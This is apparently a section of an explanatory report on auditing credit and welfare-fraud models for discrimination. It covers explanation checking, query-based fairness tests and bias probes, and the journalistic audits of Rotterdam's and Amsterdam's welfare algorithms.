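| Queries: she sends rows and gets scores back | Direct use, proxy use, shares of the group gap, inputs that look unused | Which inputs are replaceable |
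| The model file | The same, with unlimited runs and no owner in between; sometimes proof that an input is unused | Which inputs are replaceable |
| The training data and code as well | Replaceable inputs; the effects of retraining and encoding; gaps in the data behind a result | Whether the recorded outcomes are fair |

At every level of access, the auditor also needs repayment records to compare error rates and group membership records to look for proxies.

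### Checking explanations that the owner supplies

Applicants often get only a decision and an explanation. A consumer group could collect these from many people and check them against each other. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many people the group would need.

They treat an explanation as a region around a person plus a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. An example for Model B, with a cut-off of 0.7, is "the lender approves high earners with P = 1". Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, produces explanations of this kind. LIME itself roughly fits the description, with a linear rule that holds near the person. The check has three steps:

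1. Draw people at random and collect each one's data, decision and explanation.
2. For each explanation, find the other people in its region and count how often the rule disagrees with the model's decision.
3. Report the share of explanations that are wrong too often, for example for more than 10% of the people in the region.

The second step fails if nobody else is in the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality as the share of the population inside the smallest region used by any explanation. The rule for Model B covers a quarter of applicants, so a sample of 100 includes about 25 people to test it on. A rule that fixes 20 independent yes/no columns, each splitting the population in half, covers about one person in a million. Among Rotterdam's 30,000 welfare recipients, such a rule would probably apply only to the person who received it.

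The sample needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/locality. With far fewer people, any checking method will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that works with a sample of about this size, ignoring constants and logarithms:

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

λ is the locality and γ is the error rate above which an explanation counts as wrong. ε₁ is the relative error allowed in applying that threshold, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the reported share. With γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.5, the second term is 1,600 if the smallest region holds a quarter of the population, and 400 million if it holds one person in a million.

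More features can make the regions shrink very quickly. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle one differently from the other two. Any linear rule applied within a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 15 features, that limit is about one person in 4.8 million.

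Real tables can be much easier to audit. Anchors looks for the largest region it can find, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider its explanations auditable on tables with few features. SHAP supplies neither a region nor a rule, so it falls outside the framework and auditors cannot run this check on SHAP values. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the decisions and still mislead in other ways.

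### When explanations save queries

An auditor who can choose the rows is in a much stronger position. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries she needs to find out whether a feature ever changes a decision. The simplest approach is a flip test on random rows. If the feature changes the decision in 1% of cases, testing 299 pairs of rows gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. She can need far fewer queries if the owner returns a truthful explanation with each decision.

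The most useful kind of explanation is a counterfactual, which gives the nearest row that would get the opposite decision. For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough to show the relative weights of the columns. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 0.4 × income + 0.2 × postcode score + 0 × G exceeds 0.5, and each column can take any value. An applicant with 0.5 for both income and postcode score has a total of 0.3. The nearest row that would be approved has an income just over 0.9 and a postcode score just over 0.7. Income changes twice as much as postcode score because it has twice the weight, and G doesn't change because its weight is zero.

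This does not apply to yes/no columns. In Model B with a cut-off of 0.7, a high earner with P = 0 would get a counterfactual that changes only P, although income has twice the weight of P. The auditor also has to know that the model is linear.

Other explanations help less in the worst case. An anchor may add no information beyond the decision itself, so the auditor needs about as many queries as she would to learn the whole linear model without explanations. For a decision tree, the owner can return the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor may then need about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but in experiments she needed far fewer. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

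| Data and feature tested | Depth of tree | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The path method stops once it finds the feature on a path, but a tree can split on sex without the split changing anyone's decision. The auditor should therefore follow up with a flip test. Boosted trees would also be harder to audit this way, since a model like Rotterdam's would return 500 paths per person.

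These savings depend on the owner telling the truth. Suppose the decisions are genuine but the explanations may not be. To check an anchor, the auditor can run the model on n rows from its region and see how many get the promised decision. The chance that her estimate is off by Δ or more is at most:

2 × exp(−2 × Δ² × n)

This formula requires about 18,400 rows to keep the error below 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, whereas testing the feature directly took 299 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who suspects the owner of lying to ignore anchors and test random pairs.

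### Asking about pairs of people

Some owners refuse ordinary queries because an auditor could use the answers to copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a query that reveals less. The auditor submits data for one person from each group, and the owner returns only the difference between the model's decisions. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both.

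The average answer equals the gap in approval rates between the groups. In Model B with a cut-off of 0.7, random pairs give +1 in 42.75% of cases and −1 in 2.75%, for an average of 0.40. If the auditor instead pairs people with the same income, +1 occurs in 40.5% of cases and −1 in 0.5%, and the average is still 0.40. The average stays the same however she matches people, as long as those she uses from each group are typical of that group.

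A bias probe is a function that predicts these answers. ALeBi, the algorithm that Ajarra and Basu propose, learns one as follows:

1. List every probe that a model of the assumed type could produce.
2. Draw a pair at random. If all the probes on the list predict the same answer, skip it.
3. Otherwise, ask the owner and cross off the probes that got it wrong.
4. After enough pairs, pick any remaining probe and use it to compute the gap.

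Skipping uninformative pairs can save many queries. An auditor who samples decisions directly needs four times as many queries to halve the error. With ALeBi, the number of queries can grow with just the logarithm of the precision, but only if the multi-star number is finite. The multi-star number is the size of the largest set of pairs in which each pair can be the only one that distinguishes some probe from a common reference probe.

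Ajarra and Basu tested ALeBi on COMPAS, German credit data and student records. After 1,000 queries, it generally estimated the gap more accurately than direct sampling or reconstructing the model. Reconstruction sometimes reached essentially zero error, but only when it identified the right model from a finite list of candidates. In practice, an auditor would rarely know that the owner's model was on the list.

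Probes can also show how the gap varies with a feature. In Model B, the average answer is 0 when both people have the same postcode flag, which correctly points to P as the source of the gap. But Ajarra and Basu rank features by their largest disparities, which would be misleading for Model B. The average answer is 0.9 when a high earner with G = 1 is compared with a low earner with G = 0, but it doesn't exceed 0.5 for any combination of postcode flags. Income would therefore rank first, although it contributes nothing to the gap. Ajarra and Basu warn against reading probes as feature importance or as causal effects.

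### Why these results do not conflict

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who receives a random sample of people, cannot trust the explanations and wants to know how often they are right. The auditor in *XAudit* chooses the rows, trusts the answers, knows the type of model and asks about a single feature. An auditor using bias probes also assumes a type of model, and learns only how it treats one group relative to another. A true explanation can save an auditor hundreds of queries, but checking it can take more queries than it saves.

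An auditor who can choose the rows also avoids much of the locality problem. Checking an anchor takes 18,400 rows from its region, and she can make up rows if too few real people fall there. She still has to check that those rows are plausible.

All these methods fail if the owner uses a different model to answer every query. A version of ALeBi tolerates some false answers by asking about several similar pairs and taking the most common reply. On COMPAS, its error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 under an attack set to corrupt answers with 40% probability. But it assumes that the chance of a false answer is below half, and a substitute model would violate that assumption. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who answers the auditor's queries.

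### What the auditor should control

An owner who controls both the model and the explanation software can produce attribution scores that hide the model's reliance on a protected attribute. The auditor should therefore compute the scores herself and treat any scores the owner supplies as claims to test.

The auditor should draw the rows from the full list of applicants, including those the lender refused. The background rows and the encoding also affect the attribution scores, so she should choose the background rows herself and ask for the original records and the code that turns them into columns.

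Direct queries matter most, and the auditor has to make sure they reach the deployed model. One way to check is to collect real decisions from applicants, run their rows through the copy she received and compare the results. If the copy disagrees with the deployed model on 1% of applicants, 299 randomly chosen decisions give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch. She could still miss a smaller difference, or one confined to a rare group.

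### Rotterdam: the model file and the training data

For Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), journalists sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share the code behind its welfare-fraud model.

Rotterdam first released code and technical documents but no training data, which allowed only a partial audit, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The city handed over the trained model later, when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each column instead, but the file behind the charts accidentally contained the real rows for 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. The journalists never received the labels showing who had broken the rules, so they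 could not compare error rates between groups.

Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED tested all 315 inputs in two ways. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. They then ran a flip test on every row by running the model on two copies of the whole dataset, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. They counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, as the city did.

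Some columns had to change together. For example, a person with no children cannot also be a parent, and the city stored the district of residence in nine yes/no columns. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and data. An auditor who could only query the model would have had to guess them. The journalists also repeated the tests on artificial rows that resembled the real ones and got mostly similar results.

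| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only that characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's mean score is 0.01 higher | Women's mean score is almost 0.02 higher |
| Parenthood | The model flags parents at almost 1.7 times the overall rate | It flags parents of one child at 1.09 times the overall rate |
| Dutch language requirement | People who have not passed are almost twice as likely to be flagged | They are more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged |

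The direct effect of gender was about twice the gap in mean scores, because other columns lowered women's scores relative to men's. For parents, most of the difference came from other columns, such as relationship history. An auditor who ran only one of the two tests would have misjudged the effects of both gender and parenthood.

About 20 of the model's input columns described language ability. When the journalists changed the columns for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

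The city's own feature importance list put age first, with nearly three times the importance of the next input, but it did not show whether the model penalised the young or the old. Changing everyone's age showed that the young got the highest scores, and that age alone could move the average from 0.45 to 0.559. The training data gave a reason to distrust this result, because they included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

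Full access also exposed problems with the encoding. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the model stored any caseworker comment as 1 and a blank field as 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". An attribution score for that column could be correct without giving any information about what caseworkers thought.

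The article also takes the profile of a typical 30-year-old man, ranked 16,815th of about 30,000, and changes it step by step into that of a struggling single mother. Becoming a woman moves him 4,542 places towards an investigation, having two children another 2,134, leaving a long relationship 3,267 and struggling with bills 1,959. Together these changes take him past the cut-off at about 27,000. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes. SHAP addresses this problem by averaging over all orders.

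Some of the altered rows may describe people the model would never be used on. The training data were also unrepresentative, since about half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. These weaknesses affect the exact figures more than the main findings, which Rotterdam accepted. The city, which had stopped using the model in 2021, said its own tests had led it to similar conclusions and that it now considered the language columns an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

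### Amsterdam: the model and the city's totals

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, had no gender or nationality column whose values an auditor could change. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also avoided likely proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, so they could run them on invented applicants.

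Privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' rows. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned counts of right and wrong flags for eight demographic splits, such as gender and citizenship. The journalists could use these counts to calculate the error rates that were missing in Rotterdam. But they could not trace the gap to particular features without rows that recorded both nationality and the 15 inputs. They also had to trust the city's numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, although the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

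Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. In the first version, the share was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This almost closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups on the test data. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did a gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

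The improvement did not last. From June to August 2023, the city ran the model on all of the nearly 1,600 applications it received. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Chance may explain part of the reversal in a sample of that size. The model also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

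The city stopped the pilot in November 2023 and returned to selection by caseworkers. According to the 2025 Pulitzer Center article, the city's own tests had shown that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.
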